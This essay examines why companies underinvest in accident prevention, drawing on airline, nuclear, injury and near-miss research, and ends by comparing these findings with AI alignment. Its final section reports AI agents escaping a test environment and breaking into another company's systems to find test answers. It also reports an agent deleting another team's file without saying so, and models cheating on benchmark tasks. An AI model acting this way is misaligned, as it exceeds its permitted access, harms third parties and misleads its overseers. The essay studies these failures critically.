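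The link seemed strongest at airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, and Rose found no clear link at the six largest. With so few accidents, this difference could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer in Rose's data on incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The small airlines had 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin, while the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. But airlines report many incidents themselves, so a careful airline can look worse than a careless one. Rose suggested that small and large airlines may differ because regulators watch the largest more closely, or because the largest can raise money more easily in a bad year.

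Rose's results are at least as consistent with a shortage of money as with impatience. An airline that can't borrow may put off maintenance that it would pay for in a better year. An airline close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from a crash, like the firms Shavell describes that can't pay for the harm they cause. Rose's data are not enough to separate these explanations.

### Airlines close to their targets

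Peter Madsen, a management researcher, found a different pattern in 2013. According to BYU, Madsen's university, the study covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline's results with a financial goal based on its recent performance. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal. Each 10% deviation in either direction was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident, so an airline 30% above or below its goal would have had about 20% fewer accidents than one that met its goal exactly.

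The two studies disagree about airlines in deep financial trouble. Rose's estimate implies that they should have the most accidents, but Madsen's implies that they should be safer than airlines that are just about to meet their targets. Madsen's pattern suggests short-termism, because skimping on safety is most tempting when it could decide whether an airline meets its target. Airlines far above their targets don't need the savings, and those far below would miss their targets even with the savings.

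Madsen doubted that people did this deliberately, and argued that they take risks to reach goals "even if they don't realize they're doing it." Accident records can't settle this, because they don't show whether staff spent less, hurried more or paid less attention. The 915 accidents in the study also included both crashes and trivial events, such as a baggage cart striking a plane. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents, but most of those were presumably minor too.

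Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, used monthly figures for the whole US airline industry rather than the profits of individual airlines, and found more accidents and incidents when fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility rose. Managers might have cut costs in response, or worried employees might have made more mistakes. Stamolampros used health and safety violations as a proxy for managers' decisions and online reviews by airline staff as a proxy for morale, and the results favoured the first explanation. Both proxies are rough, and because the study covers only one industry, something else that changed in the same months could be responsible.

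Stamolampros also cites a 1988 estimate that a crash reduced an airline's market value by only 1% on average, or about $4.5 million. If that is typical, concern for reputation gives airlines less reason to prevent crashes than economic theory might suggest, and even an airline that values long-term profits could spend less on safety than would be best for society.

*Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) examined airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. After accounting for the airlines' finances, it found more accidents where directors were less qualified, had more outside commitments or changed more often, and fewer where chief executives had been in the job longer. The finding on chief executives fits the complaint at Texas City that managers never stayed long enough to face the consequences of their decisions. But chief executives can also lose their jobs after a crash,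 which would produce the same pattern. Airlines were also safer in countries with stricter laws and stronger enforcement. We would expect this if the law makes airlines pay for harm to others, although such countries may differ in many other ways.

### Nuclear reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

Nuclear power stations are among the places where Jensen's view that pressure to make money is healthy is most likely to hold. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, but the new owners had to sell at the market price. Some officials feared they would neglect safety to increase profits.

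*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) measured how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold, and subtracted the change over the same years at the reactors that utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of changes that affected all reactors equally, such as a new federal rule. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman acknowledged that the estimates were noisy because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, so the improvement did not come simply from running the reactors less.

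Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor is expensive. Reactors cost a lot to build but little to run, so the owner loses most of the value of the electricity during a shutdown. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 more than its running costs on each megawatt-hour (an invented figure). A day's shutdown then costs 24,000 × $30 = $720,000, and a month's costs about $22 million. A $1 million repair would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a month-long shutdown by 5 percentage points, even if the owner ignored the risk to neighbours. A utility has less reason to make the repair if its customers cover its costs whether or not the reactor runs.

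Expensive shutdowns can also tempt an owner to keep running equipment that should stop. The companies on the Deepwater Horizon put off inspecting its blowout preventer partly because of the rent that would be lost during a shutdown. Nuclear reactors have a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman thinks the improvement in safety depended heavily on that power. The improvement might not happen at a plant about to close for good, because its owner has no future profits to protect.

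In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the effect of the sales on emergency shutdowns. After correcting several problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019).

The improvement depends heavily on two years, so it is weak evidence that the profit motive made reactors safer. But neither study found that it made them more dangerous, which is consistent with the weaker half of Jensen's prediction. Neither study measured the largest risk, a catastrophic accident. Hausman had to assume that reactors with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophe, and noted that limited liability gives owners too little incentive of their own to prevent one.

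### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Injuries at work are common enough for researchers to compare thousands of workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw matched a government injury survey with the accounts of 2,251 listed US companies from 2002 to 2009. This gave them 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces, such as factories and warehouses.

Cohn and Wardlaw first looked at debt, because interest payments use up cash and lenders may refuse to lend more to a company that already owes a lot. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher. These estimates compare each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between workplaces, such as more dangerous machinery, can't explain them. Injuries were also related to past debt but not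 future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing. The researchers still did not consider this strong evidence that debt causes injuries, because something else could have changed at the same time as the debt.

They then looked at three events that raised or lowered some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 the credit crisis hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due. The cash that oil producers could spend on their other businesses also rose and fell with oil prices during the decade.

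| Event | Estimated fall in injuries if cash flow rose by one standard deviation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax break on foreign profits | 8.7% | Less certain when the comparison is within industries |
| Credit crisis | 11.9% | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes | 8.4% | Only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 companies |

None of the three tests is convincing alone, but they have different weaknesses and similar results. An alternative explanation would require that similarity to be a coincidence.

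*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) suggests that a shortage of money may not fully explain underinvestment in safety. It covers 13 increases and 20 cuts in state corporate taxes between 2002 and 2011. Injuries rose by 6% after a tax increase, and by 9.4% when workplaces were compared with those in neighbouring counties across a state border. These effects are surprisingly large, since the average increase was only 0.8 percentage points of taxable profit. But injuries did not fall after a tax cut. Companies may reduce safety spending when money is short and then spend any extra money on something else.

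A shortage of cash doesn't fit neatly into any of the four explanations for underinvestment. Managers may know about the danger, care about the long run and still turn down a worthwhile repair because the company can't raise the money. But a cash shortage is unlikely to explain the best-known disasters, because BP and Boeing had plenty of money.

### Just meeting the forecast

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel looked for a different kind of pressure, which comes from stock market analysts' forecasts of a company's quarterly profit. The share price can drop sharply if the company misses a forecast by even a cent per share. A company that only just meets its forecast is more likely than others to have taken unusual steps to do so.

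Caskey and Ozel studied more than 35,000 yearly records from workplaces owned by 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. At companies that met their earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share, about 1 employee in 24 had a reportable injury in a year, compared with 1 in 27 at the others. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Among the companies that narrowly met or beat their forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where each employee produced more, so these companies may have cut training and supervision, made people work faster, or both.

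The main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel identified companies under pressure by whether they just beat their forecasts. A company that cut safety and still missed its forecast is counted as being under less pressure, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. But a sudden rush of orders could both help a company just beat its forecast and cause more injuries, without any manager deciding to neglect safety.

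Caskey and Ozel also found a weaker link in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and at companies that depend on government contracts, for which a poor safety record can disqualify a bidder. Managers seem to protect workers better when injuries have consequences for the company that they will notice. This fits either a deliberate trade-off or inattention, and the researchers have described it both ways. They wrote that managers and employees overlook safety while trying to meet a target, but in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* (2017), Ozel said of managers that "sometimes they might decide to risk injuries."

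According to UCLA Anderson Review, a 2020 article by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workplaces had fewer violations when executives could easily travel there from headquarters. When managers were under pressure to meet profit forecasts, however, easier travel was associated with more violations. If executives merely failed to see the danger, easier travel should have helped in both cases. The reversal suggests that some of them used their closer control to push for output.

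### Taking companies off the stock market

If the stock market causes companies to neglect safety, injuries should fall when a company leaves it. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed US workplaces whose listed owners were bought by private-equity firms, which buy companies, try to increase their value and resell them. Injury rates fell by 11% to 15%, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, and the improvement lasted. Safety violations also fell.

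Private-equity firms choose which companies to buy, so they may pick those that were about to improve or that better managers could easily fix. But in a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no such fall in injury rates after buyouts of companies that were already private. If the new owners were simply better managers, those companies should have become safer too. They also found that the companies whose injury rates fell had cut more jobs in safer workplaces than in dangerous ones, so the fall did not come just from getting rid of risky work.

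Buyouts usually add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw associated with more injuries. If that finding is right and injuries did fall after buyouts, relief from stock market pressure must have outweighed the effect of the extra debt. That is good evidence for short-termism, and for the idea behind Stein's signal-jamming model that managers cut spending shareholders can't see.

Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied the opposite change in coal mines. They found that safety deteriorated when listed companies owned the mines, mainly at those whose productivity rose most. The deterioration was concentrated where shareholders probably knew least about what managers were doing, as Stein would predict, and where the previous private owner had stronger ties to the local community. The second pattern points to an externality, because an owner who knows the miners' families may care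 about harm that never appears in the accounts. However, buyers may have chosen mines where they already planned to increase production, so the type of owner might not be the cause.

Making injuries more visible to investors seems to reduce them. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* cites work by Christensen and co-authors on a rule that made mine owners include safety records in their financial reports. Injuries fell significantly, even though the same records were already public elsewhere. Mine owners presumably already knew their own injury rates, so ignorance of the danger can't have been the main obstacle to preventing injuries.

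### Whether safer firms survive

Short-termism should eventually hurt the company that practises it. Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, using 25 years of records on more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon. They counted an organisation as unsafe if its workers made disabling claims, in which someone missed at least three days of work or was likely to be permanently disabled.

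Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the team had expected safe organisations to last longer. The advantage was greatest at larger and older companies. At companies with more than 100 employees, it disappeared only when claims passed about $9 million a quarter, a level hardly any company would reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and high claims were more likely to harm companies that were young, small or growing quickly.

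If injuries do help companies survive, an externality explains the low spending on safety, because the harm falls on the workers. But a company with plenty of orders tends both to have more injuries and to stay in business, so the link may not be causal. The researchers adjusted for growth, output per worker and industry, though sometimes only with approximate measures. Studies of survival must also account for time, because an organisation that lasts 20 years has ten times as long to record an injury as one that lasts two.

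Cohn and Wardlaw found results closer to what the Oregon team had expected. Among listed companies, a one-standard-deviation rise in the injury rate went with a 6.1% fall in the company's value, and they estimated that each injury cost the company roughly $99,000. Bad management could explain part of this by causing both injuries and losses. But busy periods would tend to hide the cost of injuries in their data and exaggerate the benefit of neglecting safety in the Oregon data. Their result is therefore a good reason not to conclude from the Oregon study that neglecting safety pays.

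### From small accidents to large ones

Most of this evidence concerns sprains, falls and damaged aircraft, because disasters are too rare to study in the same way. In a hypothetical industry of 100 refineries, half have a yearly disaster risk of 1% and half have a risk of 2% because they have cut prevention. Over ten years, we would expect about five disasters in the first half and ten in the second. But even if both halves were equally dangerous, chance would split 15 disasters at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. A researcher could therefore study the whole industry for a decade and miss a doubling of the risk. By contrast, a single workplace with the average size (353 employees) and injury rate in Cohn and Wardlaw's data would have about 15 injuries in one year.

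The findings carry over only if the same decisions cause both kinds of accident. In aviation they often do, since poor maintenance or training can lead to either a damaged wing or a crash. Rose thought that fatal and non-fatal accidents probably had the same underlying causes, and estimated that low profits had a larger effect on fatal accidents, though this estimate was less precise. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a working paper by Nie and Zhao that found more deaths at Chinese coal mining companies with more debt.

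The step is harder to justify at a refinery or on a drilling rig, because a company can reduce personal injuries while neglecting process safety, as happened at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon.

The injury studies could understate the danger of a rare disaster. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose within a year of an increase in debt, soon enough for the same manager to face the consequences. If managers cut prevention even then, they would probably be more willing to cut it when the harm might take 20 years to appear. But a manager may accept a few more minor injuries and still refuse to risk an explosion that could ruin the company. We can't tell from the injury data which effect is stronger.

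The average effects are also modest compared with the neglect that investigators have described. A 12% increase would raise a 1% yearly risk of disaster to only 1.12%. But an average of 12% could mean that every company under financial pressure became slightly more dangerous, or that about one in eight doubled its risk while the rest stayed as safe as before. In the second case, disasters would come disproportionately from the few companies that cut spending too far.

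## Experiments on how people judge prevention and near misses

Accident records can show that companies under financial pressure have more injuries, but not whether their managers knew they were taking a risk. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving everyone the same facts about a danger, changing one thing, such as how an earlier gamble turned out, and comparing what people decide. If people with the same rewards and information about the danger still choose differently, incentives can't be the reason.

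### Luck that looks like good management

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

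Bosses who treat near misses as successes give their managers a reason to take risks. Suppose skipping a check leads to a disaster 2% of the time and a near miss 10% of the time (invented figures). If the boss objects only to disasters, a manager who skips the check will be in trouble 2% of the time. Treating near misses as failures too would raise that to 12%. So even a manager who understands the risk perfectly may skip the check because the boss misjudges it, which would look like ordinary short-termism in an accident record.

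Dillon and Tinsley then had students play a game, for a payoff, in which they planned a Mars rover's daily operations. The players faced a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. One group read an extra paragraph about past near misses, in which the rover had come through storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others. These figures come from *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen.

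Some of that difference could be sensible. If the 40% figure came from four failures in ten tests, three more storms without damage would lower it to four in thirteen, or 31%. But Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that the players felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. If so, giving managers a more accurate probability may not change what they do.

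### Near misses that warn people

A near miss can also frighten people into taking more care. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen (a "resilient" near miss) think the system is strong and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) think the system is fragile and are more likely to take precautions. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise, in scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

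The same event can often be described as harmless or as a near disaster. A refinery might report that a cloud of vapour escaped and drifted away without hurting anyone, or that the cloud would have exploded if a truck had been idling nearby. If the experiments are right, managers who read the second report will be more willing to pay for a repair. Describing events this way would be a cheap way to improve safety, but managers may start ignoring the reports if a company makes every small leak sound like a narrow escape.

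Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from false reassurance. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), both members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters chose less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had experienced a near miss. Newswise reported that some chose no insurance.

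This effect was less evident in at least one real evacuation. Dillon-Merrill's *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* describes research on two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted trip played only a minor part in their decisions. Real evacuees also hear from officials and neighbours, and this may outweigh a feeling of safety that would affect their answers to a short questionnaire. Most of the near-miss experiments also come from the same few researchers, so independent repeats would make the findings more convincing.

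### The normalisation of deviance

One lucky escape may make people a little bolder, but a long series can change what an organisation considers normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In January 1986, seals in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had damaged seals on several earlier flights. The design didn't allow for any such damage, but engineers studied it and judged the risk acceptable. Flights continued, and each safe return seemed to confirm that judgment.

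Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when people depart from a rule or design standard, nothing bad follows, and the departure comes to seem safe. Startups with an overfull tower at Texas City may have become routine in the same way.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. It was consistent with a risk of up to 12% per flight, by the same calculation that gave a yearly risk of up to 26% for a refinery with ten clean years.

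The students in the rover experiment felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the danger, whereas in Vaughan's account NASA's engineers changed their official judgement of what was acceptable, in documents that other people then relied on. A new manager could therefore inherit the mistake without having experienced any of the near misses. Vaughan argued that the schedule mattered because years of pressure had shaped what everyone regarded as reasonable, not because managers knowingly risked lives to keep to it.

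This explanation is easy to overuse after an accident. Some rules are too strict, and an organisation that relaxes one after years of harmless exceptions may be right to do so. To show that it was wrong, investigators would have to show that the evidence available before the accident didn't support the new standard. NASA's evidence didn't, because the damage to the seals varied from flight to flight and engineers at the contractor had warned against launching in the cold.

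### A game about security budgets

A company also has to pay for many kinds of protection long before the protection starts working. Jalali built this delay into a computer game in *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017; 2019 version co-authored with Siegel and Madnick). The players were 38 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in IT and security, and 29 master's students with none.

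Each player ran a company's security for five simulated years, starting with no defences. Once a year they could spend up to 5% of the IT budget on each of prevention, detection and recovery. Money they didn't spend on security earned profit, and the goal was to finish with the highest total profit. Five attacks came during the five years.

Waiting for the first attack was expensive because defences built up slowly and the first few infections did the most damage. If *x* of the company's 100 computer systems were infected, profit fell by a fraction √(*x*/100), so one infected system cost 10% of profit and 25 cost half. In the examples Jalali gives, a player who invested early earned noticeably less at first but did much better once the attacks began, the same pattern as in the capability trap.

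Players first had ten minutes to repeat the game as often as they liked, with the attacks always at the same times. They then had another ten minutes with attacks of random timing and strength. The professionals' best scores were not significantly different from the students' in either part. With groups this small, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so experience might have helped a little. Still, it is surprising that 15 years in the field gave the professionals no obvious advantage.

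Jalali also reports that the professionals learned to invest earlier by playing repeatedly, because those who played more runs had higher best scores. This is weak evidence of learning, since even someone who plays at random tends to get a higher best score with more attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 random attempts is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, against 1.27 for the best of six. The correlations between runs played and best score were statistically significant only among the professionals, but they were no weaker among the students (0.39 and 0.34 for students, 0.35 and 0.32 for professionals), so they don't show that experienced people learn better.

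The game is sometimes useful as a warning about delay, but it can't show how much harm the delay did, because there was no version in which defences worked immediately. Giving the prize to the player with the highest profit may have encouraged gambling in the random rounds. A player who spent little on security and happened to face late attacks could beat a careful one, and players lost only time if they did badly.

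### When people pay too much

People can also spend too much on preventing a disaster. Andrews and Ryan (2022), in *Preferences for Prevention*, studied "cost conflation", the assumption that expensive problems have expensive solutions. In their experiment, a group had to prevent a disaster together using real money. Players believed that a more damaging disaster would cost more to prevent, even when the researchers explicitly told them otherwise. They paid too much to prevent large disasters that had cheap solutions, and failed to prevent smaller ones.

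Suppose four players must each pay $2 to prevent a disaster, whatever its size. If the disaster would cost each player $3, they may assume that $1 each is enough, pay too little and suffer the loss. If it would cost each player $10, they may pay $5 each and waste $3 each.

Andrews and Ryan also found evidence that dwelling on the damage can backfire, because people decide the problem is too big to solve. That could matter to a safety manager asking for money. Some of the protections missing at Texas City and on the 737 MAX were cheap, and an executive who assumed that preventing a catastrophe must be expensive could have overlooked them. There is no direct evidence that anyone at BP or Boeing thought this way.

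Strong emotions can lead to overspending too. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, by Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser, describes an experiment in which the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance. Sunstein and Zeckhauser conclude that people take too many precautions against unlikely events that they find frightening. Plane crashes may frighten passengers in this way, but the failure of a relief valve probably doesn't frighten a manager who sees the valve as one line in a maintenance budget.

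*When Risk Perception Gets in the Way* uses a mathematical model to argue that misjudging probabilities can lead to too little prevention, particularly of health problems. People often treat a change in the middle of the probability scale as smaller than it is. By a formula that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992, a cut in risk from 50% to 40% feels like a cut of about 6 percentage points, while a cut from 2% to 1% feels like 2.3 points. Underestimating mid-range changes might explain why people don't give up smoking, but overestimating changes in small risks should make a refinery manager more willing to pay for a flare.

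However, that formula came from experiments in which people read the exact odds. Managers who judge a rare risk from their own experience have usually never seen a disaster, and may act as if the risk were zero.

### Prevention that people can't see working

Cherry and Ian Fletcher offer a different explanation, based on intangibility. They rate policies by how easily people can observe the results and by how easily people can attribute those results to a cause. They predict that people will neglect prevention and maintenance, which score badly on both, even when these are good value. For example, people give officials no credit for preventing a wildfire but blame them heavily when one happens.

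Intangibility is easy to confuse with impatience, which economists call discounting, because the benefits of prevention often arrive late. But people who are only impatient should gladly pay for protection that works this week, while people put off by intangibility will still hesitate unless they can see that it worked. Correcting someone's view of a small probability should help if they were neglecting it, but they still couldn't tell afterwards whether the spending had made a difference. Cherry and Fletcher also distinguish intangibility from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Someone can know the odds exactly and still not know why a particular year passed without harm.

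In a laboratory experiment described in *Natural Disasters and the Intangibility of Risk Reduction*, Fletcher, Cherry and Loewenstein let players contribute money to reduce one source of disaster but not another. Some players learned which source had caused a loss, and others learned only that a loss had happened. In some groups each contribution reduced the risk a little, while in others the group's contributions had to reach a threshold. Fletcher reports that players invested more after both success and failure when they could connect the results to their own actions.

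A calculation shows why knowing a disaster's source might matter. Suppose every round carries a 30% chance of an unpreventable disaster and a separate 30% chance of a preventable one, and players don't know whether their spending cuts the preventable risk to 10% or does nothing. An unpreventable disaster is not evidence against the spending. If one happens and players know the source, they also know that no preventable disaster happened, which raises the odds that the spending works by a factor of about 1.3. If they know only that there was a loss, those odds fall by a factor of about 1.4. Players who can't see the source may therefore give up on effective protection after a disaster it could not have prevented.

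Fletcher and Cherry suggest separate prevention budgets and measures that hold officials responsible over many years. The experiment supports the more modest step of telling people what caused each loss. The paper was still in preparation in April 2026 (Fletcher, 2026), so it is too early to rely heavily on the result.

People may also be unaware of failures that have already happened. *The Failure Gap* (2026) found that the public underestimated how often things go wrong in more than 30 areas of life. For every five weapons that airport security misses, people think it misses one. The paper also found that people report failures less than successes, which may be part of the reason. Better reporting within a company could therefore increase support for prevention. However, the paper's main policy result was that people who learned the true figures became less supportive of harsh punishment.

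### From individuals to companies

Besides playing for small stakes, people in most of these experiments decided alone. A refinery's budget passes through several committees, and the people on them can lose their jobs if they get it wrong. Higher stakes might make them more careful or less willing to hear bad news. Dillon-Merrill wrote in 2020 that researchers still needed to study how near misses affect groups. Some members may remember a near miss as reassuring and others as alarming, and we don't know which view the group would adopt.

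Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied how whole companies respond to near misses, using records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, they found that airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This resembles what Tinsley and colleagues found in individuals, but airlines may also have improved because the more obviously dangerous incidents alarmed regulators and insurers.

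## Where the comparison with AI alignment research holds and where it breaks down

Several writers on AI policy have cited the 737 MAX crashes as a warning to AI companies, though for different purposes. *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) uses them to argue for binding safety laws. It says executives probably mean what they say about danger, but approaching launch dates tempt them to take shortcuts, and a shortcut meant for one occasion can become a habit. But Boeing already worked under binding rules, and its own employees did most of the checking. The crashes are therefore a better argument for independent inspectors than for laws alone.

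*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that began in aerospace in the 1950s and traces accidents to managers, operators and regulators as well as to faulty parts. Dobbe thinks most AI safety work focuses too narrowly on the model itself, and warns that defences tend to weaken under financial or political pressure.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) examines who should pay if an AI system causes a disaster. It treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel, because the harm could exceed any industry's ability to pay. It also borrows documentation rules from aviation and a duty to patch from computer security.

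These arguments rely on analogy, so they are useful only if the conditions that led BP or Boeing to neglect prevention are also present at AI companies, and some clearly are.

### The price of a day's delay

Delay is a form of prevention spending, and it can cost an AI company more than it cost BP. Fortune reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If holding back a new model reduced that revenue by 5% (an invented figure), each day of delay would cost about $9 million, six times the cost of a day's delay at BP's Macondo well.

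AI companies also race each other, as Boeing raced Airbus. In November 2026, ABC News reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*). Faster development leaves less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives, though it doesn't prove that the company cut corners.

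AI companies sometimes put safety ahead of their schedules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices to take several safety steps, including delaying its model Mythos. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents that year.

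In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while looking for the answers to a security test. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Madsen and colleagues found a similar pattern at airlines, which became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious. Waiting when nothing has gone wrong would be a harder test for a company.

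### Counting the failures that are easy to count

Texas City's managers relied on injury rates, which they could measure every month. AI companies can measure how often their models cheat. The security start-up Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models in 25 scenarios made up of ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

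| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce this kind of failure. It is less clear what a low score indicates about the risk of disaster. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that small-scale cheating predicts trouble when the stakes are higher. When Elliott and colleagues tested the equivalent belief about chemical plants, they found that injury records were a poor predictor of serious accidents.

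The link may be stronger in AI, because the same model might tidy files for one customer and run critical equipment for another. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

But a low cheating rate is weak evidence of safety in rare situations. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of a million similar tasks, OpenAI would have 8,000 examples to study. A disaster that happened once in 100 million tasks would almost certainly not appear in a test of a few hundred runs. OpenAI's newest model had the best score in December, five months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Either OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, or everyday tasks don't reveal it.

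Research effort is also likely to move toward failures that people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures that already had public tests, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and tried to improve its score. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The humans had at most eight hours each, so they might have done better with more time.

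The researchers chose these failures because a test could show whether a method worked. They contrast these failures with harder problems such as scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. For those problems, someone has to judge whether a research idea is good before a test can score it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by showing AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have done barely better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below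 it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model suggests that if an hour's work on sycophancy produces a visible improvement and an hour's work on oversight produces a proposal that experts disagree about, managers who reward results will get more work on sycophancy. Cheap AI researchers could make this imbalance worse, even if total spending on alignment rises.

### A clean record from models that are too weak to do much harm

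No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, but this is even weaker evidence of safety than ten years without a major accident at a refinery. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report concluding that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would have prevented it. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

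A model that isn't capable of causing a catastrophe won't cause one whether or not it is aligned, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of alignment. Smaller failures can still reveal misalignment. Judging such a model safe because it hasn't caused a catastrophe is like judging a refinery safe mainly because its tanks are nearly empty, even though its owners are filling them.

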